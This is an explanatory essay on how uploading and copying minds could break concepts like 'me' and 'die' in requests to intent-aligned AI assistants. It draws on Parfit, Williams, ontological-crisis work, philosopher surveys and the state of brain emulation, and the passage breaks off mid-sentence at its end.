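# How Often Will New Technology Break the Concepts in What People Ask of AI Assistants?

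## What is concept breakdown, and what would make it rare or common?

People make requests of AI assistants in ordinary words, such as "me", "my family", "die", "consent" and "my own decision", and the concepts behind those words formed long before AI assistants existed. A woman who asks an assistant to write instructions for her doctors in case she "would otherwise die" relies on the assistant to share her idea of dying. She also relies on that idea to clearly apply, or clearly not apply, to whatever state she ends up in.

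A person's wish usually still has a definite meaning in a new situation. Concept breakdown occurs when a concept in the wish gives no answer in the new situation, or gives conflicting answers, and the person's existing dispositions do not settle which reading is theirs. The standard example is uploading a person's mind to a computer or copying it. How often such cases come up matters because much AI safety work aims to build assistants that try to do what their users want, and in a breakdown there may be nothing definite that the user wants.

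### Trying to do what the user wants

Researchers call that aim intent alignment. Paul Christiano, who led a language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defined it in an interview with Filan (2021) as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes to the store for apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user actually prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wants, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be aiming at the oranges themselves. An aligned assistant also has to judge whether to ask first, which depends on how much the choice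 matters to the user, how sure the assistant already is, and how annoying the question would be.

In the fruit example, the user has a preference that the assistant can discover. Christiano grants that this will not always be so simple, that "what the user wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and that working out what it means is part of the alignment problem. The definition leaves that meaning open. It covers an assistant that guesses wrong about a settled wish, but does not specify what an assistant should do when the wish has no settled content.

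### A goal that no longer refers to anything

The worry that a goal can lose its content comes from the theory of artificial agents. Peter de Blanc (2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, made up of the states and things it can represent. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the model. If the agent changes its model, the function may have nothing left to assign numbers to. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all.

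The computer engineer Wei Dai applied the idea to human beings in a post that LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* dates to December 2012. In Dai's story, a robot roams its owner's house and collects spare change. Its model of the world contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, school-level physics, and some rough psychology for the people and pets. One day a prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects as input, so it returns an error when it receives particles, and the robot crashes. The coins are still on the floor, but nothing in the new model is a coin, so the goal of collecting coins no longer refers to anything the robot can represent.

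De Blanc tried to preserve such goals by translating them. If $U$ is the utility function on the old states and a map $\phi$ takes each new state back to an old one, the agent can score a new state $s$ as $U(\phi(s))$. The map may be probabilistic, and de Blanc chooses it together with a second map in the other direction so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched the ends to the ends, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. The map split the new middle cell between two of the old ones, 50.3% to 49.6%.

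If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given the new middle cell about half the full score, and nothing in the old goal determines whether half is right. Human concepts can also be clear in extreme cases and undetermined in intermediate ones, and whether this does any harm depends on which cases a wish involves. For example, a person's wish to have their ashes scattered at sea involves only a clear case of "dead". De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models, and ARC later worked on the closely related problem of how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

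An obvious objection to using the robot as a guide to people is that people learned that apples consist of atoms and kept eating apples. Dai's explanation is that people never did the translation. They keep an everyday model whose basic items are the self, other people and inert matter, and use physics only for limited purposes. Another explanation, which would weaken the analogy more, is that some process leads from the world to each person's everyday picture of it, so wishes framed in terms of that picture are already connected to the world, whatever it consists of.

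On either account, a new theory will seldom break a human concept by itself. A new situation is more likely to break one, because it can separate features that had always occurred together, and then the everyday model no longer gives a single answer. Dai doubted that people's habit of patching that model would still work in a future where minds are copied and merged.

Even a large change of belief can leave a person's concepts intact. LessWrong cites a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear case of ontological crisis in a human. Dai thought it was a mild one at most, because a world with gods, oneself, other people and matter is not very different from the same world without the gods. The former believer may lose many goals, but "my daughter" still refers to the same child.

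### Breakdown and its milder neighbours

The definition suggests two tests. One is to set out all the facts of the new situation and see whether the concept, as the person has always used it, gives a single verdict. The other is to ask the person about the situation in several wordings and on different days, and see whether the answers agree. If they do, the person's dispositions settled the matter, even if the person had never thought about it.

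Three more familiar kinds of trouble do not count as breakdown:

- **A vague word.** "Find me a quiet hotel": hotels shade from quiet to noisy, and a plainly quiet one will do.
- **An ambiguous request.** "Send it to Sam", from a user with two friends called Sam: one question clears it up.
- **A moral disagreement.** A couple quarrel over eating meat, and both know perfectly well what meat is and where it comes from.

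The borders between these categories are less clear than the examples suggest. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists some questions that people may well get wrong while life goes on, including whether a hot dog is a sandwich and whether a fetus is a person. The hot dog question is a case of vagueness, and the answer hardly matters. The fetus question is harder to classify. A user with a firm view has a moral disagreement with other people, and an assistant acting for that user can go by that view. Another user may still be drawn to both answers after long thought, and for that user the concept has broken down. So a single public controversy can count as breakdown for some users and not for others.

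A vague concept can also break down when technology produces cases near its unclear boundary. Hopster (2023) observes in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* that the line between the inside and outside of a person's body was arguably never sharp. An artificial womb would make that line matter, for example by raising the question of whether a third party who switches the womb off has violated anyone's bodily integrity.

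It is hardest for an observer to tell whether a person has a way of extending a concept that they cannot put into words, or has no such way at all. Carlsmith compares extending concepts to new cases with out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning, which is how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. A person's past uses of a concept correspond to the training data. There may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept from those uses, but people may still care a good deal that others extend it their way, even though they cannot describe that way. If it exists, a perceptive assistant could follow it. Breakdown begins when the past uses, together with everything else about the person, fit two ways of extending the concept equally well.

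### Gap, overlap, misalignment

Hopster, drawing on work with Guido Löhr, distinguishes three ways that technology disrupts concepts. One is a conceptual gap, in which people lack the concept they need to describe or judge something new. For example, if doctors lift a baby out of an artificial womb after forty weeks, "birth" does not quite fit, because a birth involves two living beings and this event involves one.

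In an overlap, more than one existing concept seems to apply, and it is unclear which fits best. For example, people perceive social robots as alive in some sense while knowing that they are not, so both "animate" and "inanimate" seem to apply. Overlap is harmless as long as the concepts are compatible (a penknife can be both a tool and a gift). It becomes a problem when they exclude each other or call for different treatment.

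A misalignment is harder to spot because people can still apply the old concept easily. But its use no longer expresses the values they would want it to express if they thought about it. Hopster's example is the public sphere of a democracy, which people used to connect with the *demos*, the body of citizens who govern themselves. Social media give citizens and non-citizens equal access to the online debates that shape a country's political agenda. People still talk easily about public debate, but the debate is no longer tied to the people who have to govern themselves by it.

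Gaps closely match the first half of the definition of breakdown, where a concept gives no answer, and overlaps match the second, where it gives conflicting answers. Observers may disagree about which one they are seeing, but it makes little difference to an assistant in the middle of a task. Misalignment fits the definition less neatly. If reflection would lead the user to a firm correction, the user has made a mistake, as in the apples and oranges example. It is a breakdown only if reflection would leave the user with conflicting answers and no way to choose. Either way, nobody notices the problem or asks about it at the time, so any count that relies on complaints or visible confusion will miss these cases.

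### What to count

For any one concept, the rate of breakdown that an assistant has to cope with is the product of three shares:

$$\text{rate} = d \times f \times u$$

Here $d$ is the share of requests that depend on the concept, $f$ is the share of those in which the concept fails, and $u$ is the share of those failures that asking the user cannot resolve. A request depends on a concept if different readings of the concept would lead the assistant to do different things. For almost every user, "Remind me to buy milk" does not depend on the concept of "me", because the assistant would do the same thing under any reading.

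The rate of concept breakdown depends heavily on whether we count requests or important decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one request in 10,000 depends on what counts as death, that the concept fails in one in 1,000 of those, and that asking doesn't help in half of the failures. The rate is then one in 20 million requests. A user who makes 3,000 requests a year would have roughly a one in 6,700 chance of meeting such a case that year, and 100 million such users would meet about 15,000 cases. Suppose instead that we count only important decisions, and that one in twenty of these depends on what counts as death. With the other two shares unchanged, the rate is one in 40,000, which is 500 times the rate per request. So people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether breakdown is rare, because one is thinking of requests and another of important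 decisions.

Averages can also hide failures that are concentrated among a few people. Someone with a running copy of themselves might find that "me" fails every day, while everyone else has no trouble with the word. Related concepts tend to fail together too. According to Hopster, reproductive technologies strain "mother", "father" and "parent" along with "birth" and "personhood". Adding up the rates for separate concepts would therefore count some requests more than once. The value of $f$ also varies with the user. Hopster notes that a robot that blurs the line between the animate and the inanimate would not be very disruptive in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts.

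The last factor, $u$, depends on how far an assistant can rely on asking questions. Carlsmith thinks that an AI system that is unsure about a philosophical point can often just ask, but gives three reasons why it sometimes cannot. The situation may be too complicated for a human to understand, there may be no time, or the answer may depend on how the case is explained. Only the third looks like breakdown in the strict sense, because it suggests that the user has no settled view to report. In the first two, the user may have a view that the assistant cannot learn. The assistant has to act without an answer in all three, so it seems reasonable to let $u$ cover them all, though this makes the rate somewhat higher than that of strict breakdown.

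A count of cases also leaves out how much each one matters. Carlsmith argues that the features that make a case doubtful often make it matter less. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, since the pattern lacks much of what they valued in living things. If that were true of every case, breakdown could be common and still do little harm. The argument is convincing for the simulated pattern, but much less so for a doubtful case of "die" or "me", where the doubt may concern everything the person cares about most. Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, because people plausibly care a great deal about whether others are manipulating them, they have a poor grasp of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and highly capable AI systems would have to deal with the question constantly.

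One view is that concept breakdown is remote, so an intent-aligned assistant can ignore it for now and leave the hard conceptual questions until people have more capable AI to help with them. Another is that a transition driven by transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would soon make breakdown routine. Both sides can accept that $f$ is small today for most concepts and most people. They disagree about how soon $f$ will rise, for how many people, and how much of the rise an assistant could handle by asking the user.

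## What fails when a person can be uploaded or copied?

Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Manage my savings, and if I die give them to my daughter." Some years later a company scans her brain in enough detail to make a brain emulation, a computer model that behaves as her brain would. (Nobody can do this to a human brain yet.) The scan destroys Ana's brain, and her body dies. For a month one emulation runs, with Ana's memories and sense of humour. Then the company copies it, and two emulations run at once. Both remember Ana's life and expect to be able to spend her savings, and neither has a better claim.

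### Facts that used to come together

Ana had one living body and one continuous line of memory and character. Only one claimant could say with good reason "I am Ana", and the law recognised one person under her name. As long as these four facts identified the same person, Ana didn't need to decide which one she meant by "me", and her assistant could rely on any of them.

The scan separates the body from the memory and character, because the body ends and they go on. It also puts the legal person in doubt, since a doctor could certify a death while the emulation is asking the bank for a new password. The copying then separates memory and character from the single claimant. Whatever made the first emulation a good candidate for being Ana is now true of two candidates. What the assistant should do with the money depends on what Ana meant:

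| What Ana means by "me" | After the scan, with one emulation | After the copying, with two |
|---|---|---|
| This living body | She has died, so the daughter gets the savings | Nothing changes |
| Anyone who carries on her memory and character | She is alive, so the assistant keeps managing the savings | Both are Ana, and one account has two owners who may disagree |
| The only person who carries on her memory and character | She is alive, so the assistant keeps managing the savings | Neither is Ana, so she no longer exists and the daughter gets the savings |
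| The person the law counts as Ana | It depends on the death certificate | It depends on a court or a new statute |

The third reading has a strange result, even though it looks cautious. The daughter inherits on the day the company starts a second emulation, perhaps in another country, although nothing has happened to the first one.

Whether each event causes trouble also depends on what the person believed about uploading. If Ana was always sure that uploading kills, her savings already belong to her daughter, and the copying raises no new question about them. If she was sure that the emulation would be her, the assistant has no difficulty until the copying.

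### Parfit's argument about division

The best-known argument about such cases comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) uses surgery instead of computers. If surgeons moved a man's whole brain into his identical twin's body, the man would wake up with a new body, much as other patients wake up with a new heart. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere of the brain, so the man would survive if surgeons moved half of his brain and destroyed the other half. If they instead moved each half into the body of a different brother, two people would wake up, both with the man's memories and character.

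It is hard to say what has happened to him. If he has not survived, a transplant that would have saved him on its own has failed only because a second one also worked. If he is one of the two, nothing makes him that one rather than the other. If he is both, he could play tennis against himself without knowing it.

Parfit concluded that these are different descriptions of the same outcome, not rival possibilities. In his view, anyone who knows that there will be two people, each with half of the brain and all of the memories, knows everything there is to know. The only question left is which description to use, and he thought the best was that neither person is the original man.

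He then argued that this matters very little. Personal identity, on his account, has two parts:

$$\text{personal identity} = R + U$$

$R$ is psychological continuity with the right kind of cause, and $U$ is the fact that $R$ links the person to only one future person. When a person divides, $R$ holds with both resulting people and only $U$ is lost. But the man's relation to the first brother is the same in itself whether or not the second operation succeeds. So $U$ cannot contribute much to the value of surviving, and most of what people care about in survival must lie in $R$. Parfit compared a person who dreads division as a kind of death to someone who thinks a drug would kill them because it doubles their years of life. Division also adds years, but they run at the same time as the others.

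If Parfit is right, the copying makes "if I die" in Ana's instruction true on the best description, since neither emulation is Ana, yet what people fear in death has not happened. That might console Ana, but it helps her assistant much less, because $R$ can hold in full between Ana and both emulations, but they cannot each have the whole of one savings account.

The argument also applies to Ana's scan only if $R$ can have an unusual cause. Parfit allowed any cause, but someone who requires the normal cause, a continuing brain, will say that $R$ ended when the scanner destroyed Ana's brain.

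Copying may even cast doubt on whether the emulation was Ana during the month when only one ran. The same scan could have produced two emulations, neither of which would have been Ana, and an emulation's relation to her is the same in itself whether or not another exists. Some people conclude that a single emulation would not be her either. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) rejects this argument as a proof. It points out that replacing a brain bit by bit, in place, need not destroy the original either, though people often think this would preserve the person more securely. If the mere possibility of a duplicate ruled out survival, it would cast doubt on survival through gradual replacement too.

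### Williams's two descriptions of one procedure

Parfit's argument starts from confident judgements about who survives. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams had already given a reason to distrust such confidence, by describing a single procedure in two ways.

In one description, two people, A and B, enter a machine that puts the information from each brain into the other. Beforehand, the experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose selfishly which body gets which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures the person in that body anyway. That person remembers making A's choice and complains that this is not what he chose. It seems natural to say that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A was wise to ask for the money to go to the body that would have his memories.

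In the other description, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that you will first forget this conversation, then forget everything else, and then have false memories, which he will copy from the brain of another living person. None of these additions makes the torture less frightening. This is the same procedure described from A's side, and it now seems that A should fear what will happen to his body.

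Williams looked for a step at which A should stop fearing future pain. He imagined A losing his memory, then changing in character, then acquiring invented memories, then memories modelled on B's, then memories copied from B while B stays as he was, and finally B receiving A's memories too. That final step changes nothing that happens to A's body, so if A had reason to fear pain before it, it is hard to see why he should stop. According to the summary in *Williams on the self and the future* (Ninan, 2021), imagining the case from the inside supports the view that a person goes where the body goes, while imagining it from the outside supports the view that a person goes where the psychology goes.

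Ana's case differs from Williams's because his victim still has a living body to feel pain in, whereas Ana's body is gone, so someone in her position who thinks that a person goes where the body goes should expect to feel nothing. But the wording of the description could easily affect her answer too. Ana might say that she would survive if she were told that "the company will move you onto a computer", but that she would die if she were told that "the scanner will destroy your brain, and then the company will start a program with your memories". "Die" has broken down for her in the strict sense if she knows that both sentences describe the same event and still can't choose between her answers, but not if knowing this leads her to settle on one.

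Williams thought that calling a case like Ana's borderline might comfort an onlooker but would be useless to the person concerned. Someone who hears that it is undecidable whether they will be the one in pain cannot feel fear, relief or a sensible mixture of the two. A mixture makes sense when one of five people will get hurt and nobody knows which, because each of them will either be hurt or not. A borderline case will never be settled either way, so the person has no outcome to fear or hope for.

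### What philosophers and other people answer

Professional philosophers are far from agreeing on whether a person would survive being uploaded. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. One question, as listed in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 1,000 people answered it, of whom 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.4% gave some other answer.

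Another question, also found in a PhilPapers discussion document, was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" A teletransporter is an imaginary machine that scans and destroys a traveller and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Of the respondents, 35.2% chose survival, 40.1% death and 24.8% something else.

These results are weaker evidence of concept breakdown than they look, because two philosophers who disagree may each have a settled concept. Bourget and Chalmers also compared the same people's answers from 2009 and 2020 on the questions common to both surveys, including the teletransporter question. Most positions gained or lost less than two points.

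Some of the disagreement may not be about identity. In the same survey, 43.7% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, far more than thought that an upload survives. One likely reason is doubt about whether a computer could have a mind. Only 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. A person with that doubt lacks a fact about emulations, which is different from a concept breaking down. The survey also doesn't ask about a second copy, so it covers Ana's scan but not the copying.

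Neuroscientists are divided too. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists, about 1% of those they invited, and found that 34.69% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run in different physical substrates. Some respondents also seem to hold conflicting views. About 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, and about 43% agreed that mental activity is not entirely reducible to the functioning of the nervous system. If the same people answered both items, at least 6% agreed with both.

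Other researchers have a firm view. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts", and doubts that she would be alive in any meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer. If Lienkaemper had given Ana's instruction, her assistant would have good reason to pay out after the scan.

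*Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) reports the closest experimental match to Ana's two emulations. In it, 1,525 people considered imaginary accidents that split a person in two. They either divided compensation money between the two resulting people or settled their claims to an inheritance, and also said who was the original person. Most relied on memory, personality and other psychological features, and gave some weight to the body and social relationships. Many said that both people were the original, which breaks a rule of identity, because two people who are each the same person as the original must also be the same person as each other.

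Participants were judging strangers, and according to Williams that point of view favours memory over the body. They might have answered differently about their own accident. "Both" may also be a reasonable way to divide compensation money without being a considered view of who someone is. Still, people readily make this judgement about money even though it cannot be literally true, as one would expect when a concept fits a case poorly.

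Woike and colleagues based their experiments on a rule from the philosopher Robert Nozick that an assistant might try to use. Nozick held that a person continues as their closest continuer, if one is closer than all the others and close enough. Closeness depends partly on how much weight the person gives to body, memory and other features. So the assistant could learn Ana's weights, and these might settle whether the first emulation is Ana. After the emulation is copied, there is a tie, and Nozick thought it most plausible that the original person then no longer exists. A small difference, such as which continuer came first, might break the tie, but then Ana's fortune could depend on which emulation the company labelled "copy".

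Ordinary people's attitudes to uploading also depend on their beliefs about an afterlife. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* measured whether people morally approved of uploading, not whether they believed they would survive it. People who were certain of an afterlife approved of uploading less than people who were unsure or did not believe in one.

### How the failure spreads

Many other arrangements rely on the same facts about Ana, which no longer go together once she is scanned and copied. Suppose she had also told her assistant to release her medical records only with her consent, and one emulation agrees to a hospital's request while the other refuses. An earlier question is whether Ana's consent to the scan covered making a second emulation.

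Whether both emulations of a person must act to keep a promise depends on the promise. If Ana promised to sit with her father every Sunday, one emulation could keep the promise for both by calling him. If she promised to keep a secret, both have to keep it. Parfit thought a promise may bind a person less as their psychological links with the self who made it weaken. On that view, both emulations are fully bound at first, and less so as their characters change.

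After the scan, Ana's husband may be a widower, or he may still be married. If he is still married because the emulation is Ana, copying the emulation seems to give him two wives, which may be illegal where he lives.

Copying a person also creates a problem for debts and savings, because it adds people without adding money. If each emulation had a right to all of Ana's savings, anyone could double their claims on a bank by making a copy. If neither emulation counted as Ana and her debts ended with her, borrowers could escape their debts in the same way.

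"One person, one vote" fails for a similar reason. The rule gives every citizen an equal say and prevents anyone from manufacturing votes. It does both as long as each new voter has to be born and spend years growing up. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters splits 5,100 to 4,900. One emulation on the losing side could reverse the result by making 201 copies of itself. If the copies can't vote, the town excludes 201 people who may each have a life, a job and, before long, political opinions of their own. If they all share one vote with the original, nobody can manufacture votes, but each copy gets about a two-hundredth of a neighbour's say. A user who asks an assistant to "help me run a fair election for our housing association" might hold both ideals and never have had to rank them.

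Most requests, such as "translate this letter", "find the mistake in my spreadsheet" and "what can I cook with leeks?", mean the same thing whether the user is a human being, an emulation or one of fifty emulations. Unlike Wei Dai's robot, which crashed outright, an assistant with two Anas as users could do most of its ordinary work. Even part of the savings instruction still applies, because on every reading, whoever owns the money wants the assistant to guard it against fraud.

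### Were the words ever meant for such cases?

W. V. Quine objected to the method of asking what our words imply in science-fiction cases. He thought that words have no logical force beyond what people's past needs have given them, and nobody has ever needed "same person" to cover a duplicated mind. Parfit replied that these cases arouse strong beliefs in most people, and that the beliefs are about themselves, not about words.

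*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) sets out a more detailed objection from Kathleen Wilkes's *Real People* (1988). Wilkes argued that a proper experiment changes one thing and holds the background fixed. Stories about splitting people leave the background unspecified, so readers disagree because each fills it in differently. She added that biology makes splitting impossible in the world as we know it, and that if we imagine a very different world, "we do not know what we would want to say about anything".

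The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to learn from Ana's case what a person really is. It does much less damage to the claim that the meanings of "me" and "die" would not settle her case. Quine and Wilkes both suggest that our words have no settled application in such situations, which is close to what concept breakdown means. The part of Wilkes's dilemma about impossibility is also weaker for software than for surgery. Parfit himself expected that surgeons would never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, but if anyone ever makes a working brain emulation, running a second copy should take little more than another computer.

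Wilkes's point about the background still matters for predicting how often concepts will break down. A society with emulations would differ from ours in many ways, and by then people might use "die" in a sense that covers emulations. But Ana would have given her instruction before that change.

Ana's assistant controls her account, so unlike a philosopher, it has to act on some answer to whether she is alive. Suppose her daughter's university fees are due on Friday and both emulations tell the assistant not to pay. If it pays, it treats Ana as dead. If it freezes the account, it sides with the emulations for as long as the freeze lasts, and the daughter may lose her place. It could split the money among all three, but Ana never asked for that. The assistant also has no impartial person to ask. Each emulation will sincerely say that it is Ana, whichever theory of identity is correct, and the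 daughter has an interest in the answer too. The assistant should have asked Ana before the scan, though her answer might have changed from one day to the next.

Williams noted that lawyers face this kind of problem when property has gone through some bewildering change, and they just have to decide it on the most reasonable grounds that the law and the facts allow. That may be good enough for a savings account, but Williams thought it made no sense as an answer to a person's fears about their own future. If Ana had asked her assistant the night before the scan whether she was about to die, she could not have learned the answer from a ruling on who would own the account.

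## How soon could people be uploaded, and how many?

The company that scanned Ana would have needed a working emulation of her brain. To make one, it would have had to scan her brain to find out which neurons connect to which and how strongly. It would also have had to know the general rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. The scan captures what is specific to Ana's brain, but it is only a wiring diagram, which nobody can run without the rules.

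### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none.

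Scanning a brain in the necessary detail destroys it. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of pictures, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Telling synapses apart takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Hospital scanners for living brains are thousands of times too coarse, and microscopes that work on living tissue see only about a millimetre deep.

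Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know much less about slower changes, such as how synapses strengthen and weaken over hours or how new ones grow over weeks, partly because they can image a brain in full detail only once. An emulation without these slower changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory.

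In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes slow rules that would be hard to guess. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food will avoid that food later. The neurons involved seem to keep track of the new taste through chemical changes that last three to eight hours. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds couldn't make sense of the data. Byrnes also cites the roughly 30 neurons that produce rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Researchers have had the wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain what the circuit does.

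The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He argues that brains exist to process signals, so the parts of a cell that do this should be fairly separate from the rest of the cell. If so, researchers could model each type of cell and connect the models without understanding what any circuit is for. Artificial ears already work this way. The lobster is evidence against this approach succeeding quickly, though it doesn't rule the approach out. Byrnes thinks uploading is possible once people understand how the brain works, and both sides want a human wiring diagram first.

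### From worm to human

The table gives the state of the work in four animals, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues found it in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten worms | About half of the neurons | Basic movements in a simulated body, without learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Simplified whole-brain models that predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
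| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients | Whole-brain simulations with guessed wiring |

The worm shows that knowing a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Biologists published the worm's first wiring diagram in 1986, but no one has faithfully emulated a worm yet. One reason is that worms wriggle too much for anyone to record all their neurons while they move. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time.

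The human figures are smaller than the table suggests. Of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of human brain, people have fully checked the tracing of 104. In the largest human simulation, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how the team extrapolated the wiring from a hospital-type scan of one researcher's brain. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, running at 1/120 of normal speed. Although it had roughly as many neurons as a human brain, nobody had any reason to think it had uploaded the researcher.

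But mapping is improving quickly. The first worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Google's 2025 tracing software, PATHFINDER, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a scan of one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Schons calculates that the price would have to be about one cent per neuron for a human wiring diagram to cost a billion dollars. For mice, checking alone has cost about $1,000 per neuron.

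### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around, groomed itself and looked for food beside a flickering picture of a fly's brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and called the result "a real uploaded animal" in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

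Neuroscientists objected, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why by going through Eon's system step by step. When the virtual fly touches sugar, software activates the taste neurons in a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software then reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". A separate model of the fly's body, which other researchers had trained to walk and groom, carries out the instruction. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into movement, and Eon's system contained none of them.

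A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. *The digital sphinx: Can a worm brain control a fly body?* makes a similar point by experiment. The researchers trained a deliberately absurd model of a brain and body until it also behaved convincingly.

Eon's engineers had admitted most of these limits in a blog post, and Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. But if any model with real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was one before Eon worked on it. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 survey of the field, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in Eon.) The brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies responded to the episode with *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, which calls for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. A demanding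 test would require the digital fly to run indefinitely and respond to new situations as the original fly would have, and no emulation of any animal passes that test.

TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that Google Research and the Janelia research campus released a map of more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male fly in September 2026. The map includes the nerve cord, one of the missing pieces, so a future model need not take its walking movements from another source. It will still need the rules by which those neurons work.

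### Forecasts, and what they are forecasts of

Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. By his own error ranges, the costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human could take 20 to 50 more, which would be as late as the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites an older forecast by the researcher Anders Sandberg, with a median of 2064.

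Schons forecasts an emulation of a generic human brain, built from data pooled from many people. He treats transferring one person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. The difference matters a great deal for concept breakdown because a generic emulation has no original. It may raise hard questions about how to treat it, but nobody's will or savings account depends on whether it is the same person as they are.

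Surveys of experts mostly cover questions other than when people could be uploaded. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people in early 2025 when a computer system would first have subjective experience. The median answers gave a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures are not forecasts of uploading. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, at 88%, but gave them a median chance of only 15% of being the first to have it. They thought ordinary machine learning would probably produce it first. One participant pointed out that the European Union's ten-year Human Brain Project had failed to meet many of its ambitious goals. The survey also probably attracted people who take digital minds seriously, which would raise the estimates.

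All these dates depend on how much AI speeds up the work. Schons doubts that it will help enough to change his forecast much. He thinks the slow steps are physical, such as preserving, cutting and staining tissue, and that dozens of steps depend on one another, so a large improvement in one does little to speed up the whole process. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and much of what they know comes from years of practice in the lab.

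### How long after artificial general intelligence?

The most detailed attempt to work out what very capable AI would change is a 2026 memo by the LessWrong writer djbinder, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* The memo concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. djbinder agrees with Schons about the pace without AGI, thinks AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, and concludes that uploading will almost certainly come afterwards.

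The author then asks how fast uploading could follow if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. Such an AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons almost for free. It would still have to wait for cells and chemicals:

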